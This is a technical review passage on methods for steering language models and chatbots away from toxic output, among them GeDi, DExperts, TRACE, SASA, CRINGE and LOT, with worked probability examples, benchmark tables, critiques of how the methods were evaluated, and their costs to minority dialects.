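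P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

The same calculation gives the weight of a source in a latent mixture. If the model were perfect, the result would be the share of training comments with this opening that people labelled non-toxic. It therefore estimates S, but it is based on how online commenters finish their sentences, and a chatbot may finish them differently.

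The formula also takes little compute to apply. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for each candidate token, tens of thousands of times per step. A class-conditional model scores the whole vocabulary in two runs, one per label. Comparing the probabilities under the two labels also cancels out what they share. For example, a guide trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, so it doesn't push text on other subjects toward the language of film reviews.

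GeDi raises the estimate to a power, with a recommended value of 30, whereas the exact rule uses a power of 1. At 30, a token with an estimate of 0.99 keeps 74 per cent of its weight, while one with an estimate of 0.90 keeps only 4 per cent.

In a test with human raters, a guide model with 345 million parameters lowered the average toxicity of the largest GPT-2 from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Ratings of linguistic quality rose slightly. But the evidence is limited. Krause and colleagues used only 100 samples per system, and they always took the most probable token, so the test did not cover the rarer responses that sampling would produce.

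### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two auxiliary models, an expert fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. Both read the same text as the base model, and the program adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits:

new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. Adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the program in effect multiplies each token's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales. Suppose the three candidate tokens are "kind", "neutral" and "insult", and α is 1.

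| | kind | neutral | insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 3 | 1.75 | 0.083 |
| Base model times this ratio | 1.5 | 0.525 | 0.017 |
| Rescaled | 0.735 | 0.257 | 0.008 |

The probability of the insult falls from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but the harmless neutral token also becomes less likely. The ratio of 3 for "kind" is the odds that a token comes from the expert rather than the anti-expert. GeDi would convert these odds into a probability, 0.75, before multiplying. Unlike probabilities, odds have no upper limit, so DExperts favours tokens typical of polite text more strongly. The next table compares several rules on the same numbers, assuming that only "insult" leads to unsafe responses.

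| Rule | kind | neutral | insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule as in GeDi, with a power of 1 | 0.645 | 0.328 | 0.026 |
| DExperts, α = 1 | 0.735 | 0.257 | 0.008 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.830 | 0.170 | 0.0003 |
| DExperts with the base model as expert, α = 1 | 0.708 | 0.255 | 0.038 |

The exact rule keeps "kind" and "neutral" in their original proportion of 5 to 3. DExperts at α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues chose for detoxification, changes the proportion to almost 5 to 1. A chatbot using DExperts at this setting would avoid insults but also sound more like the expert's training data.

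The method can intervene before an offensive word appears. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word, so the method makes "her" less likely. Neither word is offensive, but toxic comments tend to continue with "her" rather than "his".

### The DExperts experiment

Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They ran the standard RealToxicityPrompts test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The system chose only from the base model's most probable tokens, which together made up 90 per cent of its probability, so the expert and anti-expert could not introduce unlikely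 words.

| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web pages | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, with the base model as expert | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, with two small auxiliary models | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 |
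| DExperts, with two large auxiliary models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The expert alone barely reduced toxicity, so most of the effect comes from the contrast with the anti-expert. The small pair, with 124 million parameters per model, reduced toxicity as much as the large pair but had worse perplexity. In a further test, three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi.

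DExperts also lowered the toxicity probability of the smallest GPT-3 model from 0.515 to 0.111, although OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

Human raters noticed much less of a difference. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than the reverse. This is plausible because most pairs may have contained nothing toxic to compare. If all prompts were equally risky, the toxicity probabilities in the table would mean that DExperts cut the share of toxic continuations from about 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

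These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and Perspective has changed. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested unmodified GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts from the same benchmark and reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.327, compared with 0.527 in the earlier study. Weng and colleagues measured 0.385. Raw scores from the three studies are therefore not comparable.

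### The model as its own anti-expert

An anti-expert normally requires a collection of toxic text, but the base model has already learned from plenty of it. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) describes a method that runs the model a second time with a prompt encouraging the unwanted behaviour. The program then lowers the probabilities, in the real reply, of tokens that this prompt makes more likely. The method needs no extra training, and the developer can target a different behaviour by changing a few words in the prompt. Its accuracy depends on how well the model interprets the description of the behaviour, and the paper concludes that the method reduces bias without eliminating it.

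In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) trained an anti-expert by giving GPT-2 toxic prompts, collecting 130,000 of its continuations and fine-tuning a small GPT-2 on them. The anti-expert's continuations of ordinary story prompts had an average toxicity of 0.592. During generation, the program samples each token from the original model's 10, 20 or 40 most probable tokens, giving higher probabilities to those that are less probable under the anti-expert.

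The formula has a term for the original model's preferences, but Xu, He and colleagues set it to zero, so the original model only selects the candidates. In the three-token example, this gives probabilities of 0.43 for "kind", 0.43 for "neutral" and 0.14 for "insult". The insult remains fairly likely, and the preference for "kind" over "neutral" disappears.

With 10 candidates per step, average toxicity on a 100-point scale fell from 21.6 to 14.0 for story prompts and from 49.2 to 26.1 for the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The only measure of quality was the variety of words and word pairs, which rose. But random words would also score well on this measure, and the method makes word choice more random. The examples that Xu, He and colleagues selected for publication include the harmless but incomplete continuation "This week has reminded white folks everywhere."

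### Looking ahead with a simpler model

The methods so far learn from comments or from the model's own behaviour how risky a token is. TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, instead computes S exactly, but for a much simpler imitation of the base model. The imitation is a hidden Markov model, which at each step moves at random to one of 4,096 numbered states and then draws a token from that state's list. (These states have nothing to do with a network's hidden states.) The method has four steps:

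1. The developer samples 10 million texts from the base model and trains the hidden Markov model on them. For GPT-2 Large, this took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.
2. A simple classifier assigns each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1. The score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights.
3. The program works backwards from the last token to find the average score of everything the hidden Markov model could write from each state. It does this once and stores the results.
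4. During generation, the program works out how likely each state is after each candidate token, and averages the stored results accordingly. This average, times the candidate's own weight, is the estimate of S.

Suppose the text so far is "I'm not prejudiced,", there are only two states, calm and hostile, and the state stays the same for the last three tokens. In the hostile state, 30 per cent of tokens are insults with a weight of 0.1. All other tokens have a weight of 1. The average weight of a hostile token is then 0.73, and the average score of three such tokens is 0.73³, or about 0.39. If "but" leads to the hostile state 80 per cent of the time and "and" does so 20 per cent of the time, the estimate of S is 0.51 for "but" and 0.88 for "and". The program will therefore make "but" less likely, even though the word itself has a weight of 1.

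The classifier is the weak point because it multiplies separate word weights, so it can't recognise an unsafe response made of harmless words, such as "Exactly." after a hateful remark. The conversation affects the result only through the hidden Markov model's state. Weng and colleagues found that these word weights reproduced toxicity scores far less accurately than a neural classifier did, with a loss of 0.386 compared with 0.007.

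TRACE nevertheless reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. For Google's Gemma-2B, the toxicity probability fell from 0.23 to 0.02 and perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.7. The variety of the outputs stayed the same for both models.

Weng and colleagues present these results as better than those of DExperts and GeDi, but they copied the older methods' figures from Liu and colleagues. Relative to each study's own baseline, TRACE lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity by 51 per cent, and DExperts lowered it by 40 per cent. TRACE's advantage is smaller by this measure than by the raw scores, which were 0.187 for TRACE and 0.314 for DExperts.

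Weng and colleagues did train one baseline themselves, using DPO, the preference training method. On GPT-2 Large it matched TRACE on toxicity, but its output was less varied. GPT-4o-mini rated the Gemma-2B versions from 1 to 5. TRACE scored 4.69 for non-toxicity and DPO 4.65, but DPO scored higher for fluency, 3.94 to 3.72. These ratings are a useful second check because Weng and colleagues used Perspective both to fit TRACE's word weights and to grade its output.

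### A boundary in the hidden states

Ko and colleagues take the estimate from the base model's hidden states. Their method, SASA, records the hidden state at the last token of each of 2 million human-labelled comments. It averages the hidden states of the toxic and non-toxic comments separately, then finds the flat boundary that would best separate the two groups if both had the same bell-shaped spread. A closed formula gives this boundary, so SASA needs no iterative training. Each side of the boundary is half of the hidden-state space, not a linear subspace, although Ko and colleagues call the two sides "subspaces".

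For each candidate token, SASA computes the hidden state that would result from adding the token and measures its distance from the boundary, counting the toxic side as negative. A softmax turns these distances into scores m, and the program then samples from

new probability ∝ p(v) × exp(β × m(v))

where β sets the strength. Ko and colleagues prove that this is the best possible compromise between a high average m and a small Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution. The proof treats m as the thing to maximise, so it doesn't show that the result is close to p_safe. The boundary also only describes the text so far. It helps with an opening like "I'm not prejudiced, but" only if the hidden state already resembles that of a toxic comment.

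They tested SASA mainly against RAD (Reward-Augmented Decoding), a similar method that scores candidates with a separate reward model. The table shows expected maximum toxicity and perplexity for Llama-2-7b, a base model from Meta. The "challenging" prompts are ones that consistently led earlier models to produce toxic text.

| System | Non-toxic prompts: toxicity | Perplexity | Challenging prompts: toxicity | Perplexity |
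|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.323 | 5.14 | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.217 | 5.65 | 0.684 | 5.92 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 | 6.41 | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| SASA, β = 10 | 0.286 | 5.83 | 0.829 | 5.72 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.188 | 7.01 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 | 7.59 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

SASA achieves the lowest toxicity, but it changes the text more at most settings. On non-toxic prompts, RAD with β = 500 is both less toxic and more fluent by this measure than SASA with β = 50. The same pattern holds for GPT-2 Large. SASA is clearly better only on challenging prompts at its strongest setting, where there is still a 45 per cent chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

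It worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. On challenging prompts, toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234. Ko and colleagues suggest that such training makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity. But the model was still continuing text by up to 20 tokens, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot's replies.

One published example of SASA's output shows a limit of this kind of test. The prompt is a threat that breaks off after the speaker says he will treat a woman "like". Llama-2-7b continues with a repeated slur, while SASA continues with "she deserves", which is inoffensive wording but still completes the threat.

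### Time, memory and fluency

All these methods do extra work for every token. The table compares each one with the unmodified GPT-2 Large in the same study.

| Method | Time | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, small auxiliary models | 2.0 times | 0.527 → 0.302 | 25.5 → 38.2 |
| DExperts, large auxiliary models | 3.6 times | 0.527 → 0.314 | 25.5 → 32.4 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 1.4 times | 0.327 → 0.083 | 6.6 → 12.1 |
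| TRACE | 1.1 times | 0.385 → 0.187 | 25.6 → 27.5 |

DExperts also uses the most memory, since its two large auxiliary models triple the number of parameters. SASA raised memory use from 3.1 to 3.8 gigabytes for GPT-2 Large and from 15.5 to 17.3 gigabytes for Llama-2-7b. With Llama-2-7b, SASA took only 7 per cent longer than ordinary generation.

A stronger adjustment lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent. Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. On the challenging prompts, this cut toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

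The protection also disappears when someone runs the model without the extra program, because the weights are unchanged. Anyone who controls the program can even reverse its effect. When Xu, He and colleagues did this, average toxicity on toxic prompts rose from 49 to 58. Khalatbari and colleagues' LOT method instead uses training to build a similar contrast into the weights.

### The cost to minority dialects

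Toxicity classifiers flag African American English too often, so a method that relies on their judgements, or on the labels used to train them, will steer a model away from the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 Medium. They compared non-toxic tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and collected tweets that mention minority groups, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They tested further training on non-toxic text, GeDi, and PPLM, an older and much slower method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the hidden states at every step.

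All three methods made the model worse at predicting harmless text, especially text that was in African American English or mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. Stronger settings widened the gap. Perplexity on African American English was about 3 times as high as on White-Aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times as high with strong GeDi settings.

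The power to which GeDi raises its guide's estimates helps explain such a large number. If the guide gives a harmless dialect word an estimate of 0.90 and its standard equivalent 0.99, a power of 30 makes the dialect word 17 times less likely relative to the standard one. Xu, Pathak and colleagues had to use a power of 0.3 in their main comparison because the recommended 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

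Perplexity alone could exaggerate the harm, since a model can be bad at predicting a dialect and still answer its speakers well. Crowdworkers therefore compared continuations from GPT-2 and its detoxified versions for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models were more likely to go off topic after prompts in African American English. When judging which model stayed on topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi to the original model only half as often after these prompts as after White-Aligned ones. The sample is small, but the results agree with the perplexity measurements. Speakers of African American English might have to switch to standard English to get a useful reply.

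The cause seems to be the labels more than any one method. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a model trained on the labels learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. SASA's labels may be especially vulnerable because Ko and colleagues counted any comment with a toxicity label above zero as toxic, so one annotator's misreading could be enough to make a harmless comment count as toxic.

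Xu, He and colleagues checked whether their own method, which uses no labelled comments, avoids the problem. They counted how often the output mentioned a minority group. On toxic prompts, the share of texts with such a mention fell from 0.151 per cent with GPT-2 to 0.082 per cent with their method and 0.048 per cent with PPLM. They took this to confirm the earlier finding. But if each share comes from the 5,000 texts of the main experiment, it represents fewer than ten texts. Some of the lost mentions may also have been insults, and the check didn't cover dialect.

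Ko and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b produced toxic text about actresses roughly twice as often as about actors, and that both SASA and RAD removed the difference. But this result concerns what a model writes about people, not how well it understands the way they write. Weng and colleagues did not test TRACE on dialects, but its word weights come from Perspective scores, so it could easily penalise dialect words in the same way.

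## Training a chatbot away from an unsafe distribution

Fine-tuning builds safety into the chatbot's weights instead of adjusting token probabilities during generation. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the replies in its training data, so researchers have designed loss functions that also let the chatbot learn from bad replies. LOT, the method Khalatbari and colleagues describe in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, goes further by training a chatbot towards a safe distribution and away from a toxic one.

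### Why clean data is not enough

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) explain in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that removing offensive text from the training data leaves a chatbot with no examples of how to answer a hostile message. Their chatbots often copied the user's words, so such a model might repeat an insult. Hostile messages are also common. One study they cite found that people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with each other.

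A method called "baked-in" safety keeps the hostile messages in the training data and changes the replies. Wherever a safety classifier flags the last message in a conversation or the reply to it, the program replaces the reply with a stock sentence, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot then trains on the edited data with the ordinary loss, which teaches it to avoid insults but also to change the subject.

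Xu, Ju and colleagues also collected hostile conversations for training and testing, in a dataset called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots and tried to provoke unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would consider it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, and about 40 per cent of the messages are offensive. The chatbots wrote about half of all messages and a third of the offensive ones, so roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

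The dataset is still in use. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists it among the development data for a competition on judging dialogue systems.

### Penalising the tokens of a bad reply

The simplest way to learn from a bad reply is to penalise its tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, add a term to the usual loss for each unwanted token c:

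unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p(c | text so far))

This loss, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.22 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.2, and 2.3 when the probability is 0.9. Welleck and colleagues designed it to stop models from repeating themselves, but it works the same way on the tokens of a toxic reply.

Unlikelihood training also raises the logits of all other tokens, with the largest increases for those that are already likely. Penalising one insult can therefore make another more probable.

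Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, address this by choosing a specific replacement. For each token of a bad reply, the program samples another token from the model's own most probable candidates and treats it as the better choice. If s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ the logit of the replacement, then

CRINGE loss = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

In the earlier example with the tokens "kind", "neutral" and "insult", the base model gives "kind" a probability of 0.5 and "insult" 0.2. If the program picks "kind" as the replacement, the loss is 0.34. With the expert's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, it would be 0.08. A training step lowers the logit of "insult", raises that of "kind" by the same amount and doesn't change that of "neutral". This helps only if the replacement is better. A model whose most likely candidates are all insults would learn to replace one insult with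 another, and Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reasonably good model to begin with.

CRINGE can also run in rounds. The chatbot generates new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. The chatbot can then learn from its own bad replies as well as from those written by people.

Adolphs and colleagues tested a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and used a classifier to judge its replies. To check that the chatbot could still hold a normal conversation, they also measured how much its words overlapped with human replies in friendly chats.

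| Method | Replies classified as safe | Word overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Classifier picks the best of several candidate replies | 74.6% | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The 99.9 per cent figure is probably too high, because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the chatbot's own replies for the later training rounds. The one-round result does not have this problem and is still well above the result for unlikelihood training. A separate check with Perspective also favoured CRINGE.

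The test measured word overlap only in friendly chats, so it gives little evidence of whether the safe replies were good. In one published example, the chatbot answers an obscene message by saying it is sorry the user feels that way, then adds, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

### The LOT loss

Unlikelihood training and CRINGE penalise every token of a bad reply, including the harmless ones. In "No wonder they can't stand you, loser", they would make "they" less likely as well as "loser". Khalatbari and colleagues instead use two auxiliary models to show, at each point in a reply, which tokens are typical of toxic text. LOT has four steps:

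1. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a chatbot on safe dialogue and another on toxic dialogue, then freezes their weights.
2. The two frozen copies and the chatbot in training read the same conversation. Each computes its probabilities for the next token.
3. The program compares the three distributions and adjusts the weights of the chatbot in training.
4. After training, the developer discards the frozen copies.

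The auxiliary models play the same roles as the expert and anti-expert in DExperts, but they are needed only during training, so a user's computer runs just one model at its normal speed.

If p is the chatbot's distribution for the next token, and p_safe and p_toxic are those of the frozen copies, training minimises

J = ξ·L_MLE − γ·JS(p, p_toxic) + λ·JS(p, p_safe)

L_MLE is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The term with γ rewards the chatbot for being far from the toxic copy, and the term with λ penalises it for being far from the safe copy. The coefficients ξ, γ and λ put the three terms on comparable scales and control the trade-off between safety and the relevance and coherence of responses.

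Here p_safe is the output of a fine-tuned model, not the chatbot's original distribution with the unsafe responses removed. It can still produce insults.

If γ and λ are equal, the two divergence terms raise or lower a token's probability only to the extent that the frozen copies assign it different probabilities. They have almost no effect on a word such as "they", which may be equally likely under both copies. This is an advantage over penalising whole replies if the copies differ mainly in toxicity rather than topic or style.

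### What the loss rewards

The three-token example shows how the terms interact. The expert is the safe copy, and the anti-expert is the toxic copy, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The last column gives the sum of the two divergence terms when γ and λ are both 1 and omits the language term.

| Chatbot's distribution | kind | neutral | insult | Divergence from toxic copy | Divergence from safe copy | Sum of the two terms |
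|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.039 | −0.09 |
| Same as the safe copy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Lowest possible sum | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.446 | 0.057 | −0.39 |
| Only a nonsense token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the base model to the safe copy's probabilities more than doubles its divergence from the toxic copy, from 0.131 to 0.288 bits, and removes its divergence from the safe copy. But the sum is even lower beyond that point, because a small step away from the safe copy adds almost nothing through the λ term, while the γ term still lowers the sum. The distribution with the lowest sum drops the insult entirely but also makes "kind" more than four times as likely as "neutral", compared with a ratio of 5 to 3 in the base model. Repulsion can therefore distort the harmless part of the distribution, as strong settings of DExperts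 do.

The last row adds a fourth token, a piece of gibberish to which both copies give zero probability. A chatbot that produced only this token would be as far from the toxic copy as possible. If γ is more than about 1.4 times λ, the two terms score this chatbot better than one that matches the safe copy. The language term prevents this by very heavily penalizing a model that gives almost no probability to the words people actually wrote. It also keeps replies relevant to the conversation, which matters most when the developer leaves out the safe copy.

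Repulsion also needs a measure with an upper limit. Suppose the toxic copy gives the gibberish a probability of one in a million instead of zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the gibberish chatbot from the toxic copy would then be about 20 bits, and it would keep growing as the toxic copy's probability fell. The reward for increasing it could outweigh everything else in the loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so once the two distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the reward.

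### The LOT experiment

Khalatbari and colleagues tested LOT on BlenderBot-small with conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, cut down to single exchanges. A ParlAI classifier scored the toxicity of the replies. They compared LOT with ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset, fine-tuning on its safe examples only, and Defender, which looks for the tokens that led to an unsafe reply, hides them and generates the reply again. They also trained versions of LOT that lacked one of the divergence terms or used the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

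| Chatbot | Toxicity | Perplexity | Stock sentences | Different words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-small | 3.13 | 14.8 | 10.17% | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the dataset | 2.83 | 15.7 | 0.73% | 18.7 |
| Defender | 2.48 | 8.1 | 0.01% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned on safe examples only | 1.16 | 8.0 | 0.15% | 18.0 |
| LOT without attraction to the safe copy | 1.27 | 7.7 | 0 | 17.2 |
| LOT without repulsion from the toxic copy | 1.23 | 7.0 | 0 | 17.7 |
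| LOT with Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.66 | 7.1 | 0 | 17.5 |
| LOT | 0.61 | 7.3 | 0 | 17.4 |

LOT had the lowest toxicity, about a fifth of the original chatbot's. Fine-tuning on safe examples alone achieved nearly four-fifths of that reduction, and LOT with only one divergence term did no better. Without repulsion, LOT mainly imitates a copy of the chatbot tuned on safe dialogue, which would explain why it ended up close to the model fine-tuned on safe examples. If the remaining difference is real, it comes from combining attraction with repulsion.

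The choice of divergence made little difference. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, toxicity was slightly higher and perplexity slightly lower. The danger of an unlimited reward did not appear, possibly because the fine-tuning was short or the coefficients kept the divergence terms small.

Crowdworkers also compared LOT's replies with those of two other systems. They judged LOT safer more than three times as often as the chatbot fine-tuned on the whole dataset, and nearly twice as often as Defender. They judged it more fluent almost five times as often as the fine-tuned chatbot and almost six times as often as Defender. LOT's replies were more relevant than the fine-tuned chatbot's in 60 per cent of comparisons and about as relevant as Defender's. These results agree with the automatic scores, but the crowdworkers did not compare LOT with the chatbot fine-tuned on safe examples. That comparison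 matters most because this chatbot had lower toxicity and perplexity than either of the other two systems, which Khalatbari and colleagues describe as the best-performing baselines.

### How far to trust the difference

The toxicity scores have no unit or margin of error. If they are percentages of the 2,598 messages in the test set, LOT produced about 16 toxic replies and the chatbot fine-tuned on safe examples about 30. If the two were equally toxic, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20 tests. But people wrote about half of the test messages, and if the chatbots replied only to those, the counts would be about 8 and 15. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in five tests. Most of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of replies in either case, so they may be something else, such as an average of the classifier's probabilities.

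The other versions of LOT make luck a less likely explanation. The two versions that use both attraction and repulsion scored between 0.6 and 0.7, while the two that use only one scored above 1.2. But the runs are not independent, because they share a test set and probably the same frozen copies. Repeating the runs several times from different random starting points would give much better evidence.

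The absolute scores also look too low. Roller and colleagues' classifier flagged 9.5 per cent of the smallest BlenderBot's replies to Reddit openings, and the chatbots in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue gave offensive replies about a quarter of the time. An untuned chatbot facing the same kind of provocation scored only 3.13, which suggests that the classifier scoring it missed many unsafe replies, though single exchanges may also be less provocative than full conversations.

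Khalatbari and colleagues do not specify which ParlAI classifier they used, and there are at least two candidates. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained one on Wikipedia comments and on messages that people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained another partly on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. If Khalatbari and colleagues used this one, the chatbots and the classifier scoring them were trained on the same labels, and LOT could score well by avoiding the kinds of reply labelled offensive in that dataset. The older classifier would provide a more independent test, but its single-message version would miss replies that are unsafe only in context.

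The claim that LOT preserves quality is only partly right. Its replies averaged 17.4 different words, compared with 23.3 for the original chatbot. Khalatbari and colleagues suggest that stock sentences account for some of the original's variety, but they can't account for much. Stock sentences made up 10 per cent of the original's replies, and if the rest had been as varied as LOT's, each stock sentence would have needed about 76 different words to produce an average of 23.3. LOT's replies may contain fewer different words because they are shorter. Shorter or blander replies could also help to explain the low perplexity, which Khalatbari and colleagues measured on the chatbot's own output.

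Finally, the test used single exchanges, whereas the crowdworkers who built the dataset had 14 turns to push a chatbot into unsafe replies, so it doesn't show whether LOT's protection lasts through a long hostile conversation. The test also didn't compare LOT with CRINGE, unlikelihood training or DExperts. CRINGE's figures come from a larger BlenderBot, different prompts and a different scoring procedure, so comparing them with LOT's can't show which method is better.

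### Socially aware contrastive learning

Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, also teach a chatbot to distinguish good replies from bad ones, but they compare complete replies instead of next-token distributions. They were concerned about ordinary conversations as well as hostile ones. When they fine-tuned four language models on considerate replies to problematic messages, the models still gave inconsiderate replies in casual chats. In one example, a user describes another driver opening the car door to vomit, and a conventionally fine-tuned model answers, "You should be so mad at them".

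For each training conversation, their program gathers candidate replies from a model trained to be antisocial, from the chatbot itself and, in the later stage of training, from unrelated conversations. It ranks them by multiplying two scores, their similarity to the human reply and a classifier's estimate of how considerate they are. For every pair of candidates, the loss is

max(0, cos(h, worse) − cos(h, better) + margin)

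Here h is the vector for the conversation, "worse" and "better" stand for the vectors of the two replies, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is zero once the better reply is closer to the conversation than the worse one by at least the margin. The pair then has no further effect on training, so the repulsion stops.

A small model, T5-base, was trained first on problematic conversations and then on casual ones. During generation, the program chooses among candidate replies using the same classifier and vectors. The table shows results averaged over five runs on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of chats about emotional situations. The classifier sorts inconsiderate replies into four groups. One column shows the most serious group, "Needs intervention", and the next shows the total for all four.

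| System | Needs intervention | All four groups | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5% | 34.9% | 12.3 |
| DExperts | 2.6% | 32.4% | 12.3 |
| Socially aware training | 0.9% | 13.7% | 7.4 |
| The same without antisocial examples | 4.9% | 22.5% | 8.4 |
| The same with a standard contrastive loss and no first stage | 1.7% | 17.3% | 8.6 |

Removing the antisocial examples hurt the results most, which supports the idea that a chatbot learns something from bad replies that it does not learn from good ones. The custom loss and the first training stage together had a smaller effect.

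As with CRINGE, the classifier used for evaluation was also used in training. It ranked the candidates, helped choose the final reply and then graded it. It also agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa between 0.48 and 0.67 depending on the model. The human comparisons are therefore more convincing. In 200 conversations, crowdworkers found the socially aware model more considerate than Prost, a BlenderBot model with 2.7 billion parameters, in 40 per cent of cases and less considerate in 17 per cent. A version without the first stage and the special loss was rated more considerate than Prost in 20 per cent of cases and less considerate in 32 per cent.

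This kind of training can improve a small chatbot a lot, but GPT-4, with no fine-tuning for the task, still outperformed the socially aware model. It did slightly better on considerateness, 34 per cent to 29, and much better overall, 46 per cent to 24.

### Later work on LOT

No independent team seems to have replicated LOT's results. Three of its authors developed a related method, FlatGD. *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, by Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues, describes it as fine-tuning with a safety-tailored loss and better optimisation, which fits the LOT paper's plan to improve how well the loss converges. Like LOT, FlatGD aims to handle kinds of toxicity absent from the training data while maintaining conversation quality, but it is a new method, not a replication of the LOT experiment.

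*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of contrast to a model's hidden states. It builds on the triplet loss, which compares an example with a similar one and a dissimilar one. Training pulls the similar pair together until it is closer than the dissimilar pair by a fixed margin. "Safe" and "unsafe" here refer to regions of hidden-state space.

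## What preference training does to unsafe responses

Developers of current assistants rely more on preference training, in which people or a grading model judge whole responses, than on methods such as LOT and CRINGE. In theory, the best result of this training is the original response distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the response's reward. A low reward can make an unsafe response very rare, but the factor is never zero, so the response remains possible.

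### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, first trains a reward model. This gives each response y to a conversation x a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of two responses into the probability that people prefer the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

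How often people choose one response over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 6, they choose the higher-scoring response 99.75 per cent of the time.

The second step adjusts the chatbot. If p is its response distribution and p_ref that of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this step, training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) under p − β × KL(p‖p_ref)

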